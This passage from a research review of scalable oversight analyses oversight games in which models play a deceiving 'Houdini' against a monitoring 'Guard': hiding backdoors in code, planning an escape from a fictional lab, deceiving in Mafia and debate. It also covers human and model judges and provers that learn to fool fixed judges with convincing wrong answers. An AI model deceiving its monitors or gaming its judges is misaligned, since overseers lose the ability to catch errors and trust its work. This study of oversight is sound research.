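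Houdini's rating was lower than the Guard's across the range of models but rose more steeply. If both trends continued, Houdini's rating would eventually overtake the Guard's, and a model would then be better at planting backdoors than at finding them.

The appendix gives a reason to doubt that they will. More capable models produced working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard than those of weaker models. Houdini's steep slope therefore seems to reflect ordinary programming skill. Once nearly every attempt works, more of that skill will add little, and the slope should flatten unless models also learn to hide faults better. The Guards' ratings also partly reflect their opponents' lack of programming skill.

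Wargames is the most elaborate of the four games and probably the hardest to interpret. At a fictional company called OpenMind, one model plays an AI trying to escape and another plays the Guard, the system that monitors it. Each submits five actions a month. A third model, always Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates the consequences and decides who wins. According to the forum summary of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, performance in both roles improves with general capability, but the trend is much cleaner for the Guard.

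Under the narrator's instructions, a vague plan should fail and an extremely detailed one should succeed unless the monitor's plan stops it. No plan has to work on a real computer system, so the players compete partly at writing plans that impress Gemini 2.0 Flash. We may learn something about strategic thinking from this contest, but little about whether a real escape would work.

### A wider gap, or growth on both sides

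The slopes bear directly on whether oversight gets better or worse with scale. Between the plateaus, suppose that the Guard's rating is $a_G+m_Gg$ and that Houdini's is $a_H+m_Hg$. If Houdini is $\Delta$ points ahead of the Guard in general capability, the Guard's lead in the game is

$$E_G-E_H=(a_G-a_H)+(m_G-m_H)\,g-m_H\Delta.$$

The last term is the effect of a wider capability gap. The Guard loses $m_H$ points for each extra point of gap. The middle term is the effect of both models growing while the gap stays the same, and its sign depends on which slope is steeper.

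With hypothetical slopes of 1.5 for the Guard and 1 for Houdini, the Guard would lose 100 points in the game if only Houdini improved by 100 points. If both improved by 100, the Guard would gain 50.

By this reasoning, scaling both sides together favours oversight in Mafia, Debate and Wargames and works against it in Backdoor Code. A widening gap hurts oversight in every game except Debate, where Houdini's slope is about zero, so a stronger debater does not hurt the judge. Wang instead claims, based on training experiments, that the judge's own ability matters more than the gap.

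Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight tasks so that Guards start with an advantage and have the steeper slope. This is sensible, but a developer cannot always choose the task. For example, someone has to check the code that models write, even if Guards have the shallower slope on that task.

### Crossing a large gap in steps

Nested oversight splits a large capability gap into smaller ones. A trusted Guard oversees a somewhat stronger Houdini. If the Guard succeeds, that stronger model becomes the next Guard, and so on up to the target model. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed.

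Let $\Delta_g$ be the difference in general capability between the target Houdini and the starting Guard, and $\Delta_d$ the difference between their ratings in the game. With $n$ equal steps, the ratings at step $i$ are

$$G_i=G_1+m_G\frac{(i-1)\Delta_g}{n},\qquad H_i=G_1+\Delta_d-m_H\frac{(n-i)\Delta_g}{n}.$$

The first formula moves up the Guards' line from the starting Guard, and the second moves down Houdini's line from the target. The chain succeeds with probability

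$$p(n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+10^{(H_i-G_i)/400}}.$$

When both slopes are 1, Houdini's lead is the same at every step:

$$H_i-G_i=\Delta_d-\Delta_g+\frac{\Delta_g}{n}.$$

Suppose the target is 500 points ahead in general capability and 300 points ahead in the game.

| Number of steps | Houdini's lead at each step | Guard's chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
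| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 0.151 |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 0.184 |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 0.164 |
| 4 | −75 | 60.6% | 0.135 |
| 5 | −100 | 64.0% | 0.107 |

Two steps give the chain its highest chance of success. Adding a second step raises the chance of success at each step by enough to outweigh the need to succeed twice. A third step makes each step easier again, but not by enough to offset the extra risk of failure.

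In this example, the Guard's lead never exceeds 200 points however small the steps are, because that is its advantage over a Houdini of equal general capability. Its chance of winning each step therefore stays below 76%, and a long chain will almost certainly fail somewhere, so dividing the gap into more steps cannot make up for the Guard's small advantage.

If Houdini has the advantage at equal capability, each step has less than an even chance of success, and Engels and colleagues find that a single step is best. If the game strongly favours the Guard, the best number of steps approaches $\Delta_g\ln(10)/400$, which is 2.9, or about three steps, for a gap of 500 points.

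By the same formulas, a three-step chain succeeds 99% of the time only if each step succeeds 99.67% of the time. The Guards would then need a lead of about 990 points in the oversight game over models that are 167 points ahead of them in general capability. In the example, the three-step chain gives them a lead of 33 points.

Engels and colleagues also report that a larger general gap makes oversight easier if the gap in the game stays the same. If $\Delta_g$ doubles to 1000 and $\Delta_d$ remains 300, the best chain has six steps and succeeds 76% of the time. But this is a different game, in which the Guard has an advantage of 700 points at equal capability. In the original game, a target that is 500 points more capable is also 500 points better at the game, so $\Delta_d$ rises to 800. The best chain then has four steps and succeeds only 3.4% of the time.

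### Success rates at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues put the fitted lines for the four games into these formulas and chose the best number of steps for each game. The conference abstract of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives predicted success rates at a general gap of 400 points: 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Success ranged from 15% to 18% in the first three rows of the worked example.

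Debate's predicted success rate of 51.7% seems far ahead of the other games. It is only 1.7 points better than chance, because the judge chooses between two answers and would be right half the time by guessing. Engels and colleagues note that their curve for Debate levels off at around 50% for this reason. IAIFI, the American institute for AI and physics that supported the research, summarises the result as "Debate looks workable."

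Splitting the capability gap across a chain of judges helps only if judges do better when the gap is smaller, so it offers little help here. If the debaters' line is exactly flat, the first judge does no better against a slightly stronger debater than against the target, so adding more steps can't raise the chance of success above that of the first step alone.

According to Engels and colleagues, random players almost never win the other three games. For Mafia this seems to be wrong. Suppose the game begins with a vote and the villagers draw lots each day to decide whom to remove. The first draw catches the killer with probability 1/6. If it misses, one villager goes that day and another that night, which leaves four players, and the second draw succeeds with probability 1/4. If that misses too, the villagers lose. Altogether they win

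$$\frac16+\frac56\cdot\frac14=37.5\%$$

of games. If the game begins with a night, the figure is 46.7%. Either way, drawing lots is much better than the predicted 13.5%.

The low prediction could still be right for villagers who listen to the killer, since a persuasive killer can turn them against each other. But they could always ignore the conversation. The fitted line has no floor to represent that option, so it predicts ever worse results as the gap grows. The forum summary reports that the chance of winning falls to nearly zero at gaps of around 1000 points. That cannot hold for Debate, because a judge who picks between the two answers at random is right half the time.

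So the four rates do not rank the games by how well oversight works in them. A fairer comparison would measure how much each Guard improves on the best it could do without examining Houdini's behaviour. At a gap of 400, the Guard in Debate barely beats that baseline, and the Guard in Mafia falls below it.

All four predictions also extend beyond the data. The strongest model in the study was only 274 Arena points ahead of the weakest, so with a gap of 400, at least 126 points of the range lie outside the fitted part of the curves, wherever the chain starts. Engels and colleagues assume that the lines continue straight through this region, although their own model includes an eventual plateau. The predictions are too optimistic if Guards plateau while Houdinis keep improving, and too pessimistic if the reverse happens.

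### What the ratings leave out

Chatbot Arena ratings are convenient to use because they cover almost every well-known model, but they measure which answers visitors to a website prefer. In the list Engels and colleagues used, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters has a rating of 1192 and Qwen2 with 72 billion has 1187. These similar ratings do not show that the two models are equally good at finding a backdoor. Some companies have also tested several private versions of a model on the Arena and published only the best result. Engels and colleagues call the ratings reasonably reliable but imperfect.

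The forum post *what is lmarena actually measuring* notes that recent Arena scores had departed from an earlier forecast. One of several possible explanations it considers is that models are winning votes by becoming more persuasive. If so, the horizontal axis of these graphs partly measures the skill that Houdini needs in Mafia and Debate.

Random errors in the Arena ratings would make the lines for both roles look flatter than they are, by about the same proportion, because the two roles share the same horizontal axis. The comparison of slopes within a game should therefore still hold, but predictions for a gap of a given size would not, because they depend on the slopes themselves.

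Elo also assumes that a better Guard has the same advantage against every opponent. If one Guard is rated 100 points above another, its odds of winning should be 1.8 times as high whether it faces a weak Houdini or a strong one. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was hardly better than a much smaller verifier at checking strong models' answers, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption, although the answers in that study were not meant to deceive the verifier. If the same is true of oversight games, a single rating would overstate how much a better Guard helps against the strongest Houdinis, which is the case that matters most.

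The models playing Houdini were prompted to deceive but not trained to. Engels and colleagues explain that they could not train their full range of models this way because many were proprietary. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that they left it out, and other models may have agreed to play but held back. A low Houdini rating might therefore reflect good behaviour rather than a lack of skill.

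Training an adversary to win could change the predictions substantially. If training added 100 points to Houdini's rating at every level of capability in the worked example, the best chance of success would fall from 18.4% to 9.1%, and a single step would become slightly better than two. The 100-point figure is invented, but the experiments don't rule out a larger one. Training could also help the Guards, and which side would gain more is an empirical question.

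Multiplying the chances of success assumes that the steps are independent. In the two-step chain, each step succeeds 42.9% of the time, which gives the chain an 18.4% chance of success. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero, if the two steps never succeeded together, to 42.9%, if they always succeeded or failed together. Models from the same developer are likely to share blind spots, which would make failures coincide. That would raise the chain's chance of success if each step's chance stayed the same, but shared blind spots could also make each step less likely to succeed.

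A bigger assumption in the formulas is that a Houdini that loses one game becomes a loyal Guard for the next, with all the skill that its capability implies. After catching a model that planted a backdoor, the developer would still have to retrain it and check that the retraining had worked before trusting it to oversee a stronger model. Engels and colleagues ran each game as a single step and never built a chain, so they have no data on how reliably a caught Houdini can be turned into a Guard.

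They nevertheless hope that more realistic games could eventually yield an estimate of the chance that people lose control of a superintelligent system, which they call the Compton constant. The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have estimated the risk that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. If a developer repeats the oversight process and each attempt fails with probability $p$, the chance of still being in control after $k$ attempts is $(1-p)^k$. At a failure rate of 1%, this chance drops to one half after 69 attempts. At Debate's predicted failure rate of 48.3%, it does so after little more than one. This is a good argument for very low failure rates, but a wrong verdict on a TruthfulQA question is very different from losing control of an AI system, and the games so far provide little evidence about the probability of losing control.

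The closest related experiment is Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, which covers Werewolf, another version of Mafia. Seven models played ten matches per pair and were rated by role. This supports rating deceivers and detectors separately, but the experiment produced a leaderboard and did not test whether the Guard's slope is steeper.

Researchers could now test the extrapolated lines fairly easily by replaying the same games with current models, which are much stronger than GPT-4o, the strongest Houdini in the study. Backdoor Code would be the most informative game, because its fitted lines and its appendix suggest different trends. If Houdini's rating has kept climbing past the Guard's, then strong models have learned not only to write working backdoors but also to hide them.

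## Human judges compared with model judges

Most experiments so far have used language models as judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024) describe theirs as stand-ins for people, and Engels and colleagues could plot how judges' performance changes with capability only because models are available at many capability levels. If people respond to debates differently than small models do, these results are a poor guide to oversight by people.

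Carro and colleagues tested this in 2026 by showing people and models the same kind of debate. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and the consultant in the comparison condition. The judges were 507 people, who each judged one session, and eight models of very different sizes. Together, the eight models and panels of models made more than 75,000 judgments.

### What judges believed beforehand

The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, with ten subtopics each. Each development had a general pair of statements, one true and one false. The general question for supersonic flight was whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. One specific question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or funded research into them and then gave up.

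People first chose between the general statements, then between the specific ones, and said how confident they were. After reading three rounds of debate, they answered the specific question again. About half began with the false general belief, partly because the researchers removed some responses at random where one side was overrepresented. General and specific beliefs matched in 67% of cases.

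Among 92 people who read a debate and then answered alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The consultant changed 34 people's answers, 16 to the right one and 18 to the wrong one, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debate group's initial accuracy was unusually low, since guessing would give 50%. Another 232 people read debates of the same kind and answered again before discussing them with anyone, so their results can be included too. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of 10 points is probably a better estimate than 16 points, and it is too large to attribute to chance.

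People were still wrong about four times in ten. The rules also limited how the dishonest debater could lie. It had to argue from the general false statement, for example that nobody had managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. A debater free to choose might have picked a subtler lie. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist checked them.

### Different starting points

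The models answered most questions correctly before reading the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40% after reading them (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068, just short of the usual significance threshold). According to the paper's title, people correct their judgments through debate but weaker models do not.

But a judge that starts at 85% has few mistakes to correct and many right answers to lose. If $a$ is starting accuracy, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the judge corrects and $l$ the share of right answers that it abandons, then

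$$\text{change in accuracy}=(1-a)\,c-a\,l.$$

The published figures make it possible to work out both shares.

| Judge | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (all 324) | 48.5 | 58.6 | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
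| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |

Three of the five models corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people did, and all five kept a larger share of their right answers. At their own rates of correcting mistakes and keeping right answers, people who started at 85% accuracy would have dropped to about 77%, which is lower than Claude Sonnet 4.

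The calculation shows that people's accuracy can rise and a model's can fall because of where each started, even if the model is the better judge. It doesn't predict what better-informed people would do, because many of the people's right answers were lucky guesses, which are easy to give up, and the models' few mistakes may have been unusually hard to correct.

Carro and colleagues tried to remove this difference by writing a true or false general belief into the models' instructions, which brought starting accuracy to around 50%. GPT-4o then improved by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, about as much as people did. The other three models hardly changed. It is unclear how closely an assigned belief resembles a real one, because the instructions told the model both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. When GPT-5.2 was assigned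 a false belief, its accuracy fell from 16.7% before the debate to 5.6% after it. Perhaps the debate made it clearer which answer fitted the assigned belief.

The title fits the small open models much better. Without an assigned belief, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, from 74.4% to 62.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 68.2% to 58.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, although only Gemma's fall was statistically significant. Argument order also had a large effect. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. In a comparable test, Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear order effect.

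People scored lower than Gemma before the debate, but the debate raised their scores and lowered Gemma's, so a person is not just a weaker version of a small model. In the rough model of a critic's value given earlier, people had a low $j$ (unaided score) and a positive $u$ (use of the arguments), while Gemma had a higher $j$ and a $u$ of zero or less.

### People judging stories and contested claims

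When a debate is about a story the judges can't see, they have no relevant background knowledge. In a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges' initial confidence was within five points of 50% in 91% of debates. Their accuracy was 84% when people debated and 74% when a person acted as a consultant (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, which is no real difference.

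Judges did well with GPT-4 as a consultant partly because it argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. They were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of sessions. Current models are surely more convincing than GPT-4 was, so the 80% overall judge accuracy with GPT-4 is not a safe guide to consultancy today.

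The judges also gave probabilities, and their scores depended on them. A judge who put probability $p$ on the correct answer after $t$ extra rounds scored

$$\log_2 p-0.05\,t.$$

A judge who declares the question a toss-up at the start scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. In those three, they would have scored higher by declaring a toss-up at the start, even though they were right at least 74% of the time. The scoring rule penalizes overconfidence heavily, so a judge who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores below −4.

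Strong opinions could make judging harder. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies about factual claims, with GPT-4o as debater and consultant. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

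The paper reports a larger benefit for mainstream judges, who finished 15 points higher after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 5 points and not significant. Debate improved both groups by 7 points. The benefits differ because consultancy made mainstream judges 7 points worse and sceptics 5 points better. As in Michael and colleagues' study, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

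Rahman and colleagues also used models as judges. After debate, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.7%, about the same as people, and GPT-4o scored 69.8%. GPT-4o reached 78.5% when it role-played a person with the demographics and beliefs of one of the participants. Qwen's score is weak evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model can replace human judges, because it may mostly reflect the model's prior knowledge. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, which used different questions, the same model scored 68.2% before reading any debate.

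### Deferring to the model

People who use a capable model every day tend to expect its answers to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built this expectation into the main experiment of *Confirmation Bias*. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

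The list did not help. Participants scored 73% with it and 74% without it (p = 0.19). GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so accepting every answer would have worked as well as 20 minutes of research. Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after the research. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model, although in these fields a non-expert could easily miss a contradiction. Specialists thought only 39% of the suggested research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

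Deference may also explain some of the earlier success of people working with models. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the chats from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This pattern fits a simple strategy in which people answer if they know and otherwise copy the model, but it is weak evidence on its own because harder questions probably led to longer chats.

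A quick calculation supports their suggestion. People alone and the model alone had each scored 57.2%. A person would get that score by knowing 43% of the answers and guessing the rest from four options. If people copied the model on the 57% they did not know, and it was as accurate there as elsewhere, they would score

$$0.43+0.57\times0.572\approx75.6\%.$$

The real pairs scored 75.4%, which is possible without anyone catching the model in a mistake. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same strategy would score about 97%, but people would still reject only the wrong answers they could have rejected without help. On QuALITY, where participants had no time to read the whole story, Recchia and colleagues found no such link between chat length and accuracy.

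Recchia and colleagues argue that new protocols should have to beat open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to give. They say they know of no published test in which a protocol did so with human judges and a frontier model. Elasky and colleagues have since reported large gains over open consultancy, but only with model judges. The experiments on confirmation bias did not include multi-round debate. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026), which Recchia co-authored, studies debate directly.

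### Several judges at once

Jury theory predicts that if people make different mistakes, a majority vote will remove some of those errors. After their experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate but never met. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before reading the debate and 62.5% after.

In weighted voting, each vote counts in proportion to the judge's confidence, so one person who is 90% confident can outvote two who are 40% and 45% confident. Weighting raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%, the highest of any protocol with human judges, but it also raised accuracy before the debate, to 45.8%. With weighting, two more groups were right before the debate and two more after it, so the improvement from the debate was the same. A difference of two groups out of 72 is too small to show that weighting helps.

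Voting worked about as well as we would expect from independent judges. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right 62.8% of the time. The observed rate was 62.5%, though with a margin of error of about 11 points.

Human judges' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Those who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole sample. For model judges with an assigned belief, confidence mostly followed that belief. When Claude Sonnet 4 was assigned a false belief, it was less confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

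Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies gained little from voting. A panel of three was right after the debate 95% of the time when two copies had a true belief, and 12% of the time when two had a false belief. Panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three.

Discussion usually did not make judges more accurate. After people talked in small groups, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by 5 points. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% for panels of three Claude copies that had to reach a consensus. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did improve with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but these judges also had different demographic personas, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped.

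People and models share some mistakes. GPT-4o agreed with the human judges in Rahman and colleagues' study on 67.9% of debates. Both were right about 70% of the time, so they would have agreed on 58% if their errors were independent. These figures imply that GPT-4o was wrong in about 47% of the cases that people got wrong, compared with 30% overall. A model judge could therefore catch around half of people's mistakes, but testing a protocol on GPT-4o would miss many of the cases people get wrong.

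### Sensitivity to tone

People might also fall for a confident or friendly tone, but Michael and colleagues found other causes much more often when they examined the debates that their judges got wrong. The judge had overlooked a clear argument in 38% of them and stopped after a single round in 25%. The researchers blamed rhetoric in 8% and superficial behaviour, such as a debater's style, in 13%, which is two or three cases each out of about 25 wrong verdicts.

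In the COVID-19 debates, however, GPT-4o relied mainly on conflicting evidence and rarely told stories or tried to build rapport. It had not been trained to persuade a particular judge. A prover trained on people's verdicts might learn to flatter them, while one trained on Gemma's verdicts might learn to speak first, if the format allowed it. Resistance to one of these tactics is weak evidence of resistance to the other.

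### No ladder of people

Plotting a scaling curve for judges requires a series of judges that differ mainly in ability. Model families roughly provide one, because a developer can train a small and a large model on similar data. No such series of human judges exists. Novices and experts differ in ability, but also in knowledge, motivation and attitudes to AI. Giving people more time or a better search tool changes their working conditions but not their ability.

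Human judges vary in skill. The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment were right in all 36 of their debates. Researchers could measure judges' skill beforehand and plot accuracy against it, but the range of skill would be narrow and the study expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy between two groups that are right about 60% of the time, they would need around 1,500 judgments per group. Four groups would take 6,000 judgments, or 1,100 hours at the 11 minutes per session in the COVID-19 study.

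Carro and colleagues suggest that their human judges had the largest capability gap to the debaters and still benefited from the debate. This result cannot be placed as a point on a curve fitted to models, because the humans' position on the capability scale depends on how capability is measured. They would rank below Gemma-3-4B by accuracy before the debate, but well above it by how much they gained from the debate.

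With human judges, researchers can still vary the prover. On questions about stories that only the debaters could read, human judges were right 78% of the time with GPT-4 as debater, 84% with skilled people, and 88% with the GPT-4-Turbo debaters of Khan and colleagues. Accuracy appears to rise with debater skill, but the studies used different judges and questions, and all of them let debaters quote from the hidden story. Claude Opus 4.5 is far stronger than either GPT-4 model, yet people judging its debates were right 59% of the time when there was no hidden text. A proper test would have the same pool of people judge comparable questions debated by successive models, though it would cover only the case where the capability gap widens.

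## Training a model against a fixed judge

Most of the provers in the experiments so far were not trained on their judges' verdicts. A fixed judge, which is never updated, already loses a few points of accuracy when it grades answers from newer models than the ones it was trained on. Judging is harder when the verdicts become the prover's reward. The simplest version of such training uses a fixed judge and no opponent to point out errors.

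Several of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The prover writes several answers to the same question, often eight, and the judge scores each one. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose all eight answers to the picture problem are wrong, and the judge accepts only the fluent one that ends in 31. Only that answer scores above the average, so the prover learns to write more like it.

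Judge hacking therefore appears as a rising false positive rate $f$ on the prover's own answers, without a matching rise in its accuracy $p$. If the judge accepts a share $t$ of correct answers, its acceptance rate exceeds the prover's accuracy by

$$\text{acceptance}-p=(1-p)\,f-p\,(1-t)\;\le\;1-p.$$

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses this identity to show how much hacking can inflate the judge's rating of the prover. Training can push $f$ towards 1, but the judge can overrate the prover by at most the prover's error rate. This limit is 10 percentage points for a prover that is right 90% of the time and 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time.

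A judge's false positive does no harm until the prover produces an answer that triggers it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which flaw a prover would exploit first by multiplying how often the prover already produced answers that exploited each flaw by how often the judge accepted them. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor.

### Reward that rises and then falls

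Researchers first measured this problem systematically with reward models, which learn to predict how much people would like an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, because buying enough human ratings would have been too expensive, and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model's preferences, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy.

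The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the model from its starting point. Their distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They optimised in two ways, by generating $n$ answers and keeping the one the proxy liked best, and by reinforcement learning. The gold scores followed

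$$R_{\text{best of }n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how much the model gains early on, and $\beta$ is how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tried 60,000.

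Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while in reinforcement learning $\alpha$ hardly depended on the proxy's size. The gold score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, so with $\alpha$ nearly constant, a smaller $\beta$ makes the peak later and higher. But with any positive $\beta$ the score eventually falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the amount of preference data.

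The prover's size mattered little. Gao and colleagues also optimised a 6-billion-parameter model against a proxy with 12 million parameters, making the prover 500 times as large as its judge instead of 100 times. The larger model gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the proxy overrated it by almost the same amount. They tested only two prover sizes, and they warned that the laws might not hold for models capable of manipulating the proxy, which theirs were not.

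### Accuracy that never rises

In Gao and colleagues' curves, optimisation helps at first and then hurts. With a language model as the judge, it can fail to help at all. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and judge its own answers without a reference solution. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. On the test set, the share of its own answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

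This judge was not strictly fixed, since the same model wrote and judged the answers. Zhou therefore had the original model judge answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted after training were tidy solutions with wrong arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge did not overrate the model any more than before.

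The 20% accuracy is low because Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. When the model could reason, it started at 84% on a related set of problems, and the judge ended up overrating it by only 9 of a possible 16 points. Training also doesn't always lead to hacking. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the judge's acceptance rate rose in three of five runs and stayed roughly flat in the other two.

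### The gap account and the judge account

Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2026 that hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the prover). Wang calls this the gap account, in which the difference in capability between prover and judge determines how soon and how deeply hacking sets in. In a rival account, the judge account, the judge's own ability matters instead. The distinction is important for a developer with a good judge and an improving prover, because the judge has to keep improving too if the gap account is right, while the same judge could remain about as hard to hack if the judge account is right.

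Kenton and colleagues found that a prover hacked their judge faster after they restricted the judge's reasoning. The cause could be the judge's lower ability or the wider gap between it and the prover, since the restriction produces both. To separate these explanations, an experimenter needs to compare judges of different ability at similar gaps.

Wang trained two provers, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K problems. They initially solved 33% and 61% of held-out problems. Wang used eight frozen judges from several model families and ran 12 of the 16 possible prover-judge pairings, or "cells", two to four times each.

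For each cell, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of the prover's correct answers before training. If the judge accepted a share $f_0$ of wrong answers at that point and accepts a share $f$ now, the fooled fraction is

$$h=\frac{f-f_0}{1-f_0}.$$

$h$ is 0 at the start of training and reaches 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. The *onset* is the training step at which $h$ first reaches a threshold of 0.3 and stays at or above it for two consecutive measurements. The *plateau* is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150. Wang measures a judge's discrimination by AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

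| Judge | AUC before training (0.5B / 1.5B prover) | Onset, step (0.5B / 1.5B) | Plateau (0.5B / 1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 / 0.677 | 14.0 / 17.0 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 / 0.808 | 17.4 / 22.5 | 0.82 / 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 / 0.873 | 49.4 / 44.8 | 0.37 / 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.762 / 0.697 | 18.7 / 34.4 | 0.83 / 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 0.842 / – | 23.0 / – | 0.67 / – |
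| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.759 / – | 12.9 / – | 0.99 / – |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.829 / – | 17.2 / – | 0.85 / – |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | – / 0.702 | – / 18.0 | – / 0.98 |

Before running the relevant experiments, Wang picked two pairs of cells to compare. One sets the 0.5B prover and 3B Qwen judge against the 1.5B prover and 7B Qwen judge. In both cells the judge is ahead, so a larger gap here means a larger lead for the judge. Wang measures this lead as $\operatorname{logit}(\text{AUC})-\operatorname{logit}(\text{prover accuracy})$, where $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$:

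$$\text{3B judge: } 1.69-(-0.71)=2.40,\qquad \text{7B judge: } 1.93-0.45\approx1.5.$$

The 3B judge has the larger lead, and it is also further ahead in parameters, with 6.3 times as many as its prover, compared with 4.9 times for the 7B judge. According to the gap account, it should therefore hold out at least as long. In fact its false positive rate rose from 26.5% to 86%, while the 7B judge's rose from 21.8% to 54%:

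$$h_{\text{3B}}=\frac{0.86-0.265}{1-0.265}\approx0.81,\qquad h_{\text{7B}}=\frac{0.54-0.218}{1-0.218}\approx0.41.$$

Onset came at about step 17 for the 3B judge and step 45 for the 7B judge, a factor of 2.6. Wang had planned a threshold of 0.5, which gives a factor of 3.5, but that probably exaggerates the difference because 0.5 lies just above the 7B judge's plateau. In the second pair, with smaller judges, the difference was in the same direction.

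The gap account predicts that the stronger of the two provers will hack a given judge sooner, but it took longer under three of the four shared judges. Under the 7B Qwen judge, the difference was small enough to be chance. Every judge had a lower AUC on the stronger prover's answers, so a prediction based on AUC would also have been wrong. Perhaps the stronger prover learns less from the wrong answers the judge accepts because it more often has a correct answer to be rewarded for.

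### What twelve cells can separate

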